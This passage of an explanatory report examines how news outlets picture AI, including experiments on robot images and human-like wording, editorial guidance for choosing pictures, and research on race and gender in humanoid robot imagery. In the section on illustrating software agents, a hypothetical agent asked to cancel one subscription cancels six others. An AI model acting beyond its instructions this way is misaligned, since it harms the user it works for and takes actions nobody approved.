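| Silva Luna and colleagues, article | 862 | Words only | No |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, chatbot | 868 | Words of an article; the chatbot's picture, name and tone together | No |
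| Hou and colleagues | 815 | Words only | No |

Daruwala showed half of the participants a 30-second video of a human-like robot shaking a customer's hand in a café, pictures of similar scenes, and a short story about a robot waitress. Their score on a scale of negative attitudes towards robots fell from 3.10 to 2.89. The other half saw none of this material and answered the attitude questions only once, so nobody can say how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Participants who answered the same questions before and after the heart-warming video may also have guessed what the researcher hoped to find.

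On other questions, the half who had seen the material felt closer to human-like robots and reported fewer negative emotions than the other half, but again the pictures were only one part of what they saw. Some of the statistics are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives the size of the attitude change as 0.37 standard deviations in one place and 0.41 in another, and the test statistic for it (t = 60.46) is about four times what the published margin of error implies.

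The result is still a reminder that a humanoid robot need not look threatening. Daruwala cites a 2020 review by Naneva and colleagues, covering 97 studies and more than 13,000 people, which found that attitudes towards social robots were favourable on the whole but varied with the robot's design and how people encountered it. These findings about robots may not apply to a robot picture that stands for software. But if a test groups a smiling robot waiter and a metal skull together as "robot pictures", a positive effect and a negative one could easily cancel out.

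Participants in the first German experiment read a news-style article about a study in which an AI chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version stressed benefits, and the other stressed uncertainty and possible harm. Within each version, Silva Luna and colleagues described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. All of these cues were in the text, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about pictures.

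In the version about risks, machine-like words raised trust in the AI by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with an article that had neither kind of description. Human-like words raised it by 0.28 points, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Because of how the analysis was set up, these figures apply only to the version about risks, although Silva Luna and colleagues present them as general effects of the wording. In the version about benefits, trust was the same with machine-like words as with neither description (0.48 − 0.48 = 0), and slightly lower with human-like words (0.28 − 0.40 = −0.12).

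This is roughly the opposite of the American pattern. The film villains seemed to have the most effect beside a text that matched them, whereas the German descriptions had the most effect beside a text with the opposite tone, perhaps because worried readers found them reassuring. One experiment used pictures and the other used words, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But editors can't assume that a picture generally has more effect when it matches the article's tone.

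In the second German experiment, people chatted about brain–computer interfaces with one of two versions of a program. Kai had a human portrait and wrote warmly, while InfoBot had a picture of a chip and wrote in a terse, factual style. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points out of seven, but did not trust it significantly more. Because the name and tone also changed, the experiment can't show how much of the difference, if any, the portrait caused. A chatbot's portrait also serves a different purpose from a picture above a news story.

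Hou and colleagues ran the most careful test of wording. They took passages from published articles about language models or recommendation systems and prepared two versions of each, one that described the systems in human terms and one that didn't. For example, one version mentions how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentions only the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and whether people could lose control of it.

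For the two technologies combined, the results favoured "no effect of the wording" on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and so can provide evidence that an effect is absent or tiny, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. A separate group read articles about severe dangers from AI and were markedly more negative about its effect on society afterwards, so a single reading session was enough to change some opinions.

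Human-like pictures may not matter either, but they are harder to overlook than a verb such as "think", because they give a program a face and hands and readers see them before the text. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown readers the same AI article with either a stock robot or a more accurate picture above it and compared what they understood.

### A test that would settle the matter

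Such an experiment would not be hard to run. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with different pictures and measured demand for the outlet's newsletter, though they compared a real photograph with an AI-generated one. The best partner for a test of robot pictures would be a newspaper that could vary the pictures in its own newsletter, with its readers' consent.

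The articles should be real, complete with headlines and captions. Half could be about everyday software, such as chatbots and recommendation systems, and half about catastrophic AI risk. Each article would run with no picture, a stock humanoid robot, a film villain, or an alternative such as a photograph of people using the system in the story, chosen at random for each reader. The researchers would need at least ten different pictures of each kind. The film villains used in 2020 were one Terminator, one logo and one Ultron, so nobody can tell whether another villain would have had the same effect. The researchers would use a pilot study to match the pictures for size and for how striking people find them, as Powell and colleagues did.

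Readers see these pictures for years, and both Bingaman and colleagues and Hou and colleagues point out that a study that shows a picture only once may miss effects that build up slowly. A longer study could give each reader two stories a week for six weeks, all with the same kind of picture and about the same kind of subject. Readers would answer questions before the first story, after the last one, and a month later. The final round would show whether any effect lasts once the pictures stop.

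The questions would cover more than support for AI:

- Comprehension: what the article reported, and also whether the system has a body, whether it acts without instructions, and who operates it.
- Perceived risk: how likely and how serious readers think particular harms are, with separate questions about errors, lost jobs, surveillance and loss of human control. A robot could make an attack by machines seem likelier and a wrongly refused loan seem less so, and a single score for "risk" would hide both changes.
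- Attitude: the three questions from 2020, so that the results can be compared.
- Behaviour: whether people open the article, finish it and stay subscribed.

Hou and colleagues quizzed people on each article and excluded anyone with fewer than seven correct answers out of nine. This removed 25 of the 200 people who read about language models described in human-like terms and 38 of the 200 who read the plainer version. In a test of pictures, the same rule could exclude the readers a picture had confused, so the quiz score should count as a result. Any check for inattentive participants should come before the first picture.

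Such a check is necessary because many people click through online surveys. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. This would have removed about three quarters of the participants in each experiment, so they loosened the rule before analysing the data.

The questions asked before and after should also be the same, or rotate at random. Hou and colleagues used different ones on some topics, including the effectiveness of safety testing. This does little harm when they compare two groups that answered the same questions. But when they report that one group lost confidence in safety testing after reading about dangers, part of the change could come from the difference in questions.

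The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each. For a difference of 0.2, that is roughly 390 per group. Detecting a 0.2 difference in a picture's effect between two kinds of article takes four groups instead of two, with about twice as many people in each, so the total rises from about 780 to over 3,100. Testing all four kinds of picture with both kinds of article takes eight groups and nearly 6,300 people, before allowing for dropouts. Measuring everyone's views beforehand would reduce the number somewhat. By comparison, each of the 16 groups in 2020 had about 120 people.

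The researchers should publish their main comparisons in advance, so that nobody can pick out the two most extreme groups afterwards. For stories about software, the most important comparison would be how well readers understand the story with a stock robot and with the alternative picture. If six weeks of robot pictures left readers no more likely to believe that a chatbot has a body, and the margin of error was narrow, the argument that these pictures cause misconceptions would be much weaker, though an editor could still reject the robot as the wrong picture for the story. If the robots did mislead readers, that would be a reason to replace them even if support for AI had not changed.

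## Choosing a picture that fits the technology

No experiment has shown whether a stock picture of a robot misleads readers about the software in a story, so an editor choosing a picture has to weigh the critics' arguments. The evidence for each argument is very different, so they are easier to judge separately, although critics tend to present them as a single case against pictures of robots and brains.

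### What the pictures are accused of

One complaint is that the pictures misstate what a system can do, which an editor can check by comparing the picture with the product. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a post by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on the blog AI as Normal Technology, gives an example from CNN in 2019. The article was about programs that find patterns in medical images, but the picture showed a robot arm shaking hands with a person. Kapoor and Narayanan add that such pictures give readers the false impression that AI tools have bodies, but their evidence was a reading of more than 50 news articles rather than a study of readers. Dihal and Duarte cite research showing that non-experts tend to equate AI with robots, though non-experts could have got that idea from films instead of newspapers.

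Dihal and Duarte also objected to brains in 2023 because AI systems are "highly specialised", but this no longer describes the leading models. One chatbot can now write code, translate a contract and describe a photograph. A glowing brain is still a poor picture of such a program, mainly because it doesn't show what the program is for. A robot at a keyboard understates what a chatbot can do, since a chatbot can answer thousands of people at once.

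Critics also say that a machine with a face hides the people responsible for it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, gives the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident, where people may talk about the car's poor judgement when the responsibility lies with its developers or operators. It also calls for controlled, long-term research on how much human-like framing matters.

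The closest experiments give this complaint little support, though they didn't test pictures. Hou and colleagues asked people to rank who was most responsible for failures such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Human-like wording made no meaningful difference to how they ranked the developer. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers responsible even when they saw the AI as a leading cause of the harm. Adding a developer to the chain of events lowered their ratings of the human user but barely changed their ratings of the AI. These results suggest that mentioning the developer in the story may matter more than whether the AI has a face.

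The pictures may also suggest that AI has a mind. Mustaklem told the Reuters Institute that a lone brain, or a robot in a thinking pose, makes AI seem cleverer than it is. The closest evidence concerns products rather than pictures. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper about AI translation, summarises an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features. The finding may not apply to readers glancing at a news picture, who are in a different position from passengers. It also fits poorly with some critics' claim that human-like pictures frighten people.

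Dihal and Duarte do say that, and they call the fears "misplaced". The 2020 experiment with film villains found little or no average effect on support for AI, although it didn't measure fear. Testing pictures can't settle whether the fear of AI overthrowing people is misplaced. The narrower complaint that an android with a gun misrepresents autonomous weapons is more convincing, because these weapons look more like drones than soldiers.

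Finally, critics say that pictures of robots and brains take the place of pictures showing the labour and natural resources behind AI. To fill this gap, AI4Media, a European research network, commissioned three artists and held an open call, which produced 14 pictures of subjects such as human labour and resource extraction. Robpictures leave these subjects out, but so do chat windows and portraits of chief executives, and nobody has shown that readers think less about labour after seeing a robot than after seeing one of those. An editor can still use a picture to show what an article plays down. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan criticise a 2019 *New York Times* feature on Bakpax, an educational product, for neglecting the teachers who wrote and digitised the assignments, and a photograph of one of those teachers at work would have helped.

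### Romele and Vrabič Dežman on the wider problem

Romele considers these pictures a blind spot in AI ethics. By Romele's account, the 881-page *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020) doesn't have a single line on how to communicate about AI. Its cover is a stock picture from iStock. In the original, a circuit board turns into a face from left to right. The cover reverses the picture, so a human being seems to turn into a circuit board.

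AI ethics is usually about how people should use or treat AI systems. Romele wants it also to study "imaginaries", the shared hopes and fears that help determine which systems people develop. Romele thinks the stock pictures fail ordinary standards of accuracy so obviously that there is little to discuss. The more serious objection is political and draws on the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, for whom politics depends on who gets to see, speak and disagree. Romele argues that the pictures keep outsiders at a distance and act as an anaesthetic. People can look at thousands of them without thinking critically about AI, and become less sensitive to its problems and more resigned. A good article doesn't necessarily help, because many people scroll past the picture without reading the article.

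Romele prefers "pensive" pictures, which prompt more than one line of thought. One example is Fabien Zocco's artwork *Black Box*, in which black cubes creep around the floor for no apparent reason. Another is Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's *Anatomy of an AI System*, a huge map of the labour, data and raw materials behind an Amazon Echo.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the other complaints. A picture that numbs people presumably doesn't also terrify them, and Zocco's cubes don't show how any AI system works, so they would fail a test of accuracy. Romele's paper is theoretical and reports no test on viewers.

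Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, summarises research on how the same pictures feed AI hype, the exaggeration of what the technology can do. AI is partly a promise to investors and the public, and pictures of a glowing blue future help make it seem inevitable. Vrabič Dežman thinks this can happen without anyone planning it, because editors pick what is available, search engines keep familiar pictures near the top, and image generators learn from the old pictures and produce more of them. The pictures therefore contribute to the hype, but they aren't all-powerful.

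Vrabič Dežman did not measure how these images affect the public, and writes that they "have left few fooled". If so, the complaint that they spread misconceptions is weaker than most critics suppose, and readers lose a chance to learn something. Vrabič Dežman also thinks better pictures alone cannot solve the problem. One newsroom's choice will hardly change what search engines show, so the best reason to replace a robot picture is that another would serve the readers of that story better.

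### The case for a symbolic picture

A defender of the robot picture can reply that it is a symbol, like the scales newspapers put above court reports, which no reader takes literally. A symbol tells readers what the story is about and gives them a reason to stop. A researcher in the AIhub discussion guessed that robots stand in for AI so often because they are "a bit more visual".

Research on ordinary stock photographs supports part of this defence. *Generic visuals in the news as public images* (Kennedy, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) cites Machin and Polzer's observation that such photographs increasingly serve as part of a page's design instead of as testimony. Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 35 people in Britain who read news online. The interviewees called stock photos in general "boring" and "lazy", and one young woman took them as a sign of low-quality news. But when they discussed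 particular pictures, they often connected them with their own emotions and experiences. Generic pictures can evidently engage people, but it is less clear whether pictures of robots do, because technology was one of nine topics on offer and was not among the four that interviewees chose most often.

*Generic visuals, news production and professional authority in the news industry* (Anderson, Kennedy and Aiello, 2025) found that staff at three British news organisations justified using such pictures partly by appealing to their relationship with the audience. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues advise against robots for stories about language models, but acknowledge a 2018 study by Hung which suggests that a picture's composition, emotion or symbolism may matter more than its exact content. According to the trade advice in *Five rules to make your article images more engaging*, readers are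 more willing to share an article that combines a striking picture with a strong message. But none of these sources compares a robot with a more accurate picture. Mustaklem suspects that accurate pictures would attract more readers because they would help people understand the story.

A symbol works when readers know that it is one, and a robot is harder to recognise as a symbol than the scales of justice are, because most people have a fair idea of what happens in a court and fewer know what a language model is. Progress in robotics is adding to the problem. Companies now sell humanoid robots, so readers could easily mistake a realistic one above a story about software for a photograph of the product. A toy or an obvious drawing is safer. The case for using a robot as a symbol is strongest for stories about AI in general, such as a debate in parliament, and weakest when the article names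 a particular system that looks nothing like the picture.

### Four questions to ask in order

Dihal and Duarte's guide is more useful for everyday decisions. The UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council funded the year-long project behind it. In 2022 the team held four roundtables, where journalists, academics, marketers, artists and technical staff described the pictures they needed, and four workshops on how to supply them. Dihal and Duarte drew four principles from these conversations: honesty, humanity, necessity and specificity. They also listed subjects that participants could not find good pictures for, including image recognition and anything aimed at children.

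The guide records expert opinion, and the project started largely from the assumption that the usual pictures of AI cause misconceptions. LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022), which invited people to contribute, gave its aim as dismantling "dangerous misconceptions" about AI. The meetings therefore didn't test that assumption. An editor can use the principles without sharing it, since accuracy is reason enough to change a picture, as it is for a headline.

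Asking first whether the article needs a picture saves time, because the search can end there if it doesn't. The next question should be which system the picture is supposed to show, since nobody can judge its accuracy without knowing that.

1. Necessity: does the picture have to show AI at all? For a publication about AI in agriculture, Dihal and Duarte recommend using farming pictures as much as AI ones.
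2. Specificity: which system is the story about, and what do people use it for? In Oxford Internet Institute's *Can AI visuals move away from blue brains and cyborgs?*, Mustaklem distinguishes computer vision from language models, and administrative tools from products for consumers. The reporter will usually know.
3. Honesty: does the picture show only what the system can do? A humanoid robot with a stethoscope fails this test for a story about software that reads X-rays.
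4. Humanity: who built the system, who runs or uses it, and whom does it affect? Can the picture include any of them?

### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank moves part of its telephone service to a chatbot. If the news is that 300 people will lose their jobs, the picture can show the call centre or the people who work there, and doesn't need to show AI.

If the story is about how well the chatbot works, its subject is a program inside the bank's app, so an honest picture would show a customer holding a phone with the real chat window open and no account details visible. Including the customer also answers the fourth question. The stock alternative is a white robot in a headset, which AI Myths singles out as a mistake.

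If a bank's chatbot has given customers wrong information about their mortgages, the story is about who is responsible for the mistake. A photo of the bank's headquarters or chief executive would then be better than one of a phone. Either may look dull beside a picture of a robot, but it shows readers whom to complain to.

### A warehouse robot

A picture of a robot suits a story about a warehouse robot because the story is about a physical machine, but a picture desk can still choose the wrong kind of robot. A search for "warehouse robot" may turn up a humanoid holding a box when the story is about a flat platform that rolls under shelves or an arm bolted to the floor. AI Myths describes a similar case, in which a news outlet reported on a study of people's reactions to black and white robots. The picture showed two robots that were almost certainly not the ones in the study.

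The best choice is a photograph of the actual machine at work. It may also correct a common impression of what robots are like. A participant in the AIhub discussion who gives talks about robots considers it a good sign when a lay audience thinks of industrial robots, because people usually think of the Terminator.

Workers belong in the picture if they load the robots, repair them or pack boxes beside them. If the robots run in a fenced area closed to people, a photo of a smiling employee among them would be misleading, and a portrait of a repair technician outside the fence would be better.

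### A software agent that acts over the internet

An AI agent is harder to illustrate. Suppose a woman asks one to cancel a magazine subscription, and it cancels six other subscriptions as well. The only machines to photograph are her laptop and some distant servers, but there is a record of what happened. The picture desk could run her instruction next to the six confirmation emails, or photograph her at the kitchen table with the emails on the screen.

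A picture of a robot at a laptop would be wrong for a story about AI agents, but less wrong than it was a few years ago. Critics used to object that such pictures made AI seem to act by itself. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists "attributing agency to AI" first, and a journalism professor at one of Dihal and Duarte's roundtables said that "the human is always in the loop". Today's agents have no hands, but they often act without anyone approving each step, so the independence the picture suggests is partly real.

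Accuracy can conflict with the aim of showing people. A photograph of a person watching the screen attentively would include a human being, but it would mislead readers if the agent did its work while she slept. An empty chair in front of a lit screen would be more accurate. Editors can then show the people involved in another way, for instance with a portrait of the customer or of someone from the company that runs the agent.

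### When a robot is the right picture

AI Myths advises against illustrating an article with a humanoid robot unless the article is explicitly about humanoid robots. The rule still works, but more articles are now about them. An article about a humanoid robot being tested in a car factory should have a picture of that robot, but an article about a chatbot from the same manufacturer should not. A picture of a film robot is also appropriate for an article about that film.

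Other advice is less reliable now than when it was written. AI Myths mocks pictures of robots using office equipment, because a machine could have such functions built in. That objection still makes sense for a robot using a calculator. But manufacturers give robots a human shape largely to let them work in rooms and with tools designed for people, so a picture of a humanoid opening a door or pushing a trolley may be accurate. Dihal and Duarte wrote in 2023 that a humanoid robot with a stethoscope was unlikely ever to exist, and an editor would be unwise to rely on that now.

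Even for a story about humanoid robots, a stock picture of a generic one is a poor choice, because models differ in what they can do. The picture should show the model in the article, preferably doing something the reporter saw it do. For older and research models, AI Myths recommends the ABOT database, a collection of pictures of real human-like robots.

### What a caption can repair

A caption can supply facts that the picture leaves out. A photograph of a humanoid robot folding towels at a trade fair looks like proof that the robot can do laundry, but readers will judge it differently if the caption adds that an employee was steering it from the next room. A caption can also name the company behind a system, which partly addresses the complaint that pictures of AI hide who is responsible, and it can explain that a picture is an artist's impression or a film still.

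The Reynolds Journalism Institute, at the University of Missouri, advises newsrooms to state below every picture where it came from, such as a staff photographer, a stock site or a company handout. This credit line helps readers spot publicity material, but crediting a stock library for a picture of a robot doesn't make it clear that the chatbot in the article has no body.

How much readers take from a caption is uncertain. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite research in which the picture often influenced readers more than the text when the two conflicted. In the war-reporting experiment by Powell and colleagues, the text had more influence, at least on views about intervention. Neither finding is specifically about captions.

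A caption can't make an unrelated picture relevant. If a story about a bank's chatbot ran with a stock photo of a robot, a caption explaining that the chatbot is only software would be accurate, but it would mostly draw attention to the wrong choice of picture. The caption would also disappear when somebody shared the story, leaving the robot unexplained. Editors should choose another picture if the first one misleads without its caption.

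## Checking race and gender in pictures of humanoid AI

A picture of a humanoid robot can fit its story and still draw a complaint, because a human-looking body tends to appear to have a race and a sex. The best-known complaint about race is *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who were both at the University of Cambridge. (Dihal later wrote the Better Images of AI guide with Duarte.) Cave and Dihal argue that the English-speaking West pictures intelligent machines as both white in colour and racially White. Much of the dispute since then is about whether people see a white-coloured machine as racially White.

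### What Cave and Dihal found and what they infer

Cave and Dihal collected examples from robotics, voice assistants, films and stock images. Among real robots, they point to the white shells of Nao and Pepper, both common in research, and to Sophia, a talking robot with the face of a pale-skinned woman. A voice assistant's accent or dialect can also suggest a race. When a member of Apple's Siri team asked about adding African American English, the boss answered that Apple's products were for "the premium market". In films, White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop and the android "replicants" of *Blade Runner*, and a White actor voices HAL 9000.

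The stock images matter most to a picture desk. On 13 April 2020 Cave and Dihal ran two Google image searches through Tor, a browser that hides the user's location and history. Many of the top results for "artificial intelligence" were brains and circuits, too abstract to have a race. Two showed White human hands and two showed humanoid robots that were white in colour, so four pictures from this search support the claim that AI is portrayed as White. The second search, for "artificial intelligence robot", supports it much better, since most of the figures were white in colour, racially White or both. The University of Cambridge announced that all the non-abstract results had Caucasian features or were literally white. This summary merges race and colour, which the paper tries to keep separate.

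To explain the pattern, Cave and Dihal use the sociologist Joe Feagin's idea of a "White racial frame", the stereotypes, stories, images and feelings through which Western societies rank races. They offer three explanations:

- Mostly White designers treat White as the normal way for a human to look, and so make White machines without noticing. Cave and Dihal think this can't be the whole answer, because the same industries often draw aliens as non-White. Ming the Merciless, the emperor in *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian caricature.
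- People imagine AI as intelligent, professional and powerful, and the frame reserves these qualities for White people. Even *Blade Runner*, whose plot resembles a slave revolt, has White rebels.
- White machine servants complete a fantasy of leisure in which the people of colour who now do much of the cleaning and caring have disappeared.

The second explanation is the most useful to an editor, because it predicts that a robot doctor is more likely to look White than a robot cleaner. But Ming doesn't fit this explanation well either, because his creators didn't make him White even though he is a powerful ruler who threatens Earth.

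Cave and Dihal also predict three harms. The pictures could strengthen the link between intelligence and White people, and so affect who applies for AI jobs and who gets them. They could place machines above people of colour in an imagined ranking, which might make people trust an automated decision about a Black applicant even more readily. And they could steer public debate towards the risks to White professionals, although AI may hurt poorer groups more.

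Cave and Dihal call for more research on all three. Dihal was firmer in the university's announcement, predicting that the image of AI as White would hold back the careers of people of colour in the field. No published experiment appears to have tested whether news pictures have this effect.

### Why more varied robots may not help

The philosopher Shelley Park doubts that illustrators can solve the problem of race in AI imagery just by drawing more non-White machines. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, agrees that AI's Whiteness deserves attention but argues that the roles given to non-White machines also matter. Darth Vader, the half-machine villain of *Star Wars*, has the voice of a Black actor, James Earl Jones, and stands for the dark side. Bender, a robot in the cartoon *Futurama*, comes from a factory in Mexico, drinks and gambles. Cave and Dihal had noted that a White actor voices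 Bender, but Park replies that casting a Mexican actor would not remove the stereotype.

Park also reads the Terminator differently from Cave and Dihal. They take Arnold Schwarzenegger's character as evidence that White audiences can imagine only a White machine as their superior. Park sees a "dark" figure, filmed in shadow among dark metal androids, who comes to murder the White mother of humanity's saviour. Both readings are plausible, which is a weakness of this kind of evidence, because a still from the film can't show whether viewers associate the character with White superiority or with the savage who threatens it.

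Cave and Dihal (2021) answered in *Race and AI* that pictures of AI can vary without being diverse. White people and White-looking machines get a wide range of parts, from genius to child, while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. This creates what they call a "diversity dilemma", an idea they take from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2019) argues in *Robotics has a race problem* that engineers who build only white robots risk being accused of racism, while building Black, Brown or Asian ones risks portraying people of those races as slaves. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, and in 1930 the American company Westinghouse made a "Rastus robot", a caricature of a Black servant with black rubber skin.

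Cave and Dihal discuss three options for illustrators: avoiding the human form, openly criticising the link between race and role, or showing powerful AI as non-White. Avoiding the human form is by far the easiest for a newsroom. A single stock picture leaves little room to criticise the stereotype it shows, and some readers might see a Black android in charge of a city as a threat.

### White plastic and White people

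*The White of the AI*, an article in the online magazine Quillette, objects that white is just a common colour for plastic, and compares a white robot to a white bathtub or fridge. It counts only 39 images in Cave and Dihal's paper, 35 of them from the two searches. The 18 results for "artificial intelligence robot" show fewer than ten different robots. The article also calls the blue backgrounds more striking than the white faces, and notes that millions of non-White people already work in AI.

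Quillette is right that the sample is small, but some of its other points are weaker. It complains that the paper leaves out the Black and Japanese androids of the television series *Westworld*, even though Cave and Dihal name the series as a recent exception. The number of non-White engineers doesn't show whether the pictures put anyone off, since there might be more such engineers without the pictures. Quillette also doesn't discuss the experiments that Cave and Dihal cite, which are directly relevant to the comparison with a fridge.

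Sparrow argues that race exists only because people sort one another into races, so a robot has a race if most people who meet it respond to it as they would to a person of that race. Sparrow grants that nobody assigns a race to toasters or washing machines, but people might assign one to humanoid robots. Sparrow also provides a better count than a page of search results. Of 125 fairly human-like robots in the ABOT database, 82 were white all over or nearly so, another eight were mostly white, and only three were mainly black or brown. Sparrow thinks the designers probably just wanted their robots to look futuristic, but their intentions don't determine how viewers see the robots.

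In *Robots and racism* (2018), Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, including Sparrow, recoloured photographs of the robot Nao to match the skin of Black and White people, then asked participants for the robot's race. Between 53% and 70% named the race whose skin tone had been used, according to Cave and Dihal's summary, and between 7% and 20% chose "does not apply". The question may have encouraged people to name a race, but they could easily have declined.

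Bartneck and colleagues also used a "shooter bias" game, which psychologists devised to study police shootings. Figures holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a soda can appear on a screen for less than a second, and players must shoot only the armed ones. In the original version, players were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and quicker to spare unarmed White men than unarmed Black men. Bartneck's team found a similar bias when the figures were robots.

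Tobi Ogunyale, De'Aira Bryant and Ayanna Howard objected that the researchers had prompted participants to think about race by asking about Black and White Americans before the game. Their 2018 study, *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, showed 198 people videos of a small robot in either black or white plastic and asked which emotion its gestures expressed. The colour made no significant difference to how well people recognised happiness or anger, or to how intense they thought the emotion was. But participants weren't asked about race, and they could have seen the robot as Black without misreading its gestures.

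Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, met the objection by removing the human figures from the game and asking about race only afterwards. In the first experiment, with 106 Americans, the bias remained only for unarmed robots. Players took about 6 or 7 milliseconds (roughly 1%) longer to spare the darker one. In the second, with 312 people and an additional brown robot, the overall bias was no longer significant (p = .07). Addison and colleagues write that the brown robot removed it "entirely". This slightly overstates the result, because players were still slower to spare the dark version of one of the three robot models. Cave and Dihal cite the paper as further evidence of shooter bias against robots but don't mention that the overall bias was not significant in the larger experiment.

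Recent results are just as divided. *A Kind Apart* (Banks and Koban, 2022) found that a humanoid robot's skin tone and sex traits had little influence on how people stereotyped it. According to Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*, participants seemed to see a robot primarily as a robot.

*From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2025) reports a study in which 421 Americans picked one of six robots for each of four jobs. The robots differed only in colour: four human skin tones, silver and teal. For a hospital, 28% chose the lightest skin tone and 4% the darkest. For a construction site, 9% chose the lightest and 19% the darkest. For each job, between 45% and 55% chose silver or teal, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random.

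In a second experiment, 617 other people saw a human worker in each scene. The odds of choosing the robot that matched the worker's skin were about six times as high when the worker fitted a stereotype, such as a Black athlete, as when the worker didn't. Part of that gap existed without the photographs of workers. Participants in the first experiment, who saw no workers, chose the robots that fitted the stereotypes about 17% of the time and the robots that matched the second experiment's other workers 8% of the time, an odds ratio of about 2.5.

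Participants rarely mentioned race when they explained their choices. *Why That Robot?* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) sorted 4,146 explanations with the help of an AI model. About half were practical, and only 48 referred to a stereotype or to the participant's own identity. One person chose a dark robot for the construction site because it would show less dirt. He, Zhang and Barfield suspect that such reasons often hide a bias that people don't notice. Some of the reasons may still be true, since mud shows less on brown.

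These studies don't quite settle Quillette's objection. The shooting games and job experiments used robots in human skin tones, whereas the stock robot is usually glossy white. Only Ogunyale and colleagues used ordinary black and white plastic, and they found no difference. People do seem willing to give a race to a robot with human colouring, so the comparison with a fridge fails for figures like Sophia, though it may well hold for a white shell with a blank visor. Nearly all the participants in these studies were American. Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist who observes people with real robots in Europe and Asia, told Scientific American that race had not come up as a significant factor.

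### Female assistants, male thinkers

The pattern for gender is different. Park argues that journalists and bloggers picture AI as a man alone with his thoughts, while companies sell it as an attentive woman. Park re-examined Cave and Dihal's 18 results for "artificial intelligence robot" and classed 14 of the figures as male because of their heavy brows, square jaws and broad shoulders. The other four looked childlike. None smiled, and several rested their chins on their hands like Rodin's *Thinker*. Companies gave Siri, Alexa and Cortana female names and patient, soothing voices. The count of 14 is one person's judgement of a few designs, some of which appear more than once, but an editor can easily do the same count on a site's own archive.

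Small details are enough to make a robot look male or female. In the podcast episode *Robots and Racism* (Bartneck, 2019), the psychologist Friederike Eyssel describes experiments in which longer hair or a different body shape changed how people judged a robot. Participants saw the male version as more capable of acting on its own and the female version as warmer, and they matched each with jobs typical of its apparent gender. An illustrator who gives a robot receptionist long hair and a robot surgeon a square jaw is therefore probably repeating a stereotype that viewers will recognise.

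Female robots also attract sexual comments. Megan Strait, a robotics researcher, told Bartneck about a study of YouTube comments on videos of 24 robots. Commenters used stereotypes, violent language and sexual remarks most often about very human-like robots that looked female. In a follow-up on three female androids, the Black and Asian ones drew more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the White one. The follow-up had only one android for each race, so the difference could come partly from the particular machines or videos. YouTube commenters are not typical newspaper readers, but a publication that posts such a picture on social media should expect some similar replies and moderate them.

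Films divide roles by gender in a similar way. Park notes that female machines are often seductresses, love interests, maids or mothers, and male ones are often fighters. A film still can therefore introduce sex or violence that isn't in the article. A still of Ava, the female android in *Ex Machina*, would be a strange choice for a story about software that schedules appointments. A publicity photograph of a real robot can have the same effect. Cave and Dihal's paper includes a picture of Sophia in a lacy blue dress with a black band around the waist. A plainer photograph would tell readers more about the machine.

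Pictures of the people who make AI raise a question of fairness to real men and women. Men made up 62% of the people in the German pictures from 2022/23, but this doesn't show that picture desks preferred men, because reporters had already chosen most of these people as the protagonists of their articles. If a company's founder is a man, a picture of a man is accurate. Picture desks have more freedom with generic pictures, such as "a programmer at work", and reporters have some freedom in choosing whom to interview.

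### What an editor can check

The manufacturer has already chosen a real robot's colour, and changing it in a photograph would misrepresent the machine. The editor can still choose the angle, the setting and the people around it. If a white robot stands beside several people, the editor can also check who gives it instructions and whom it serves.

To check a drawing of a humanoid robot, editors can imagine a person in its place, with the same face, body, clothes and job. If they wouldn't print a picture of a woman in that pose above a story about office software, they shouldn't print the robot. They should look at facial features as well as colour, since a blue or silver android can have the face of a White model. They should also check any human hands, since two of the four pictures that supported Cave and Dihal's first search were of hands. The same checks apply to pictures from image generators,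 which can reproduce the same patterns from older pictures.

Other problems show up only across many pictures, since one White robot or one portrait of a man proves nothing about a publication. An auditor of a year of AI coverage can add columns to the codebook for whether a humanoid figure looks male, female or neither, what job it is doing, and whether each real person pictured builds AI, comments on it, uses it or is affected by it. Recording these roles matters because the pictures could show equal numbers of men and women even if most of the men are founders and most of the women are customers.

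Recolouring a robot is quick, but it can create another problem. If a desk has a stock drawing of a white robot carrying a tray to a hospital patient and asks for a brown version, it gets a picture of a brown servant, which is the other half of Sparrow's dilemma. Black colouring can also be read in different ways. Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is mostly white with a black head. Scientific American reports that one critic saw blackface and the fantasy of a Black servant in its 2021 launch, whereas Sparrow reads the design as White.

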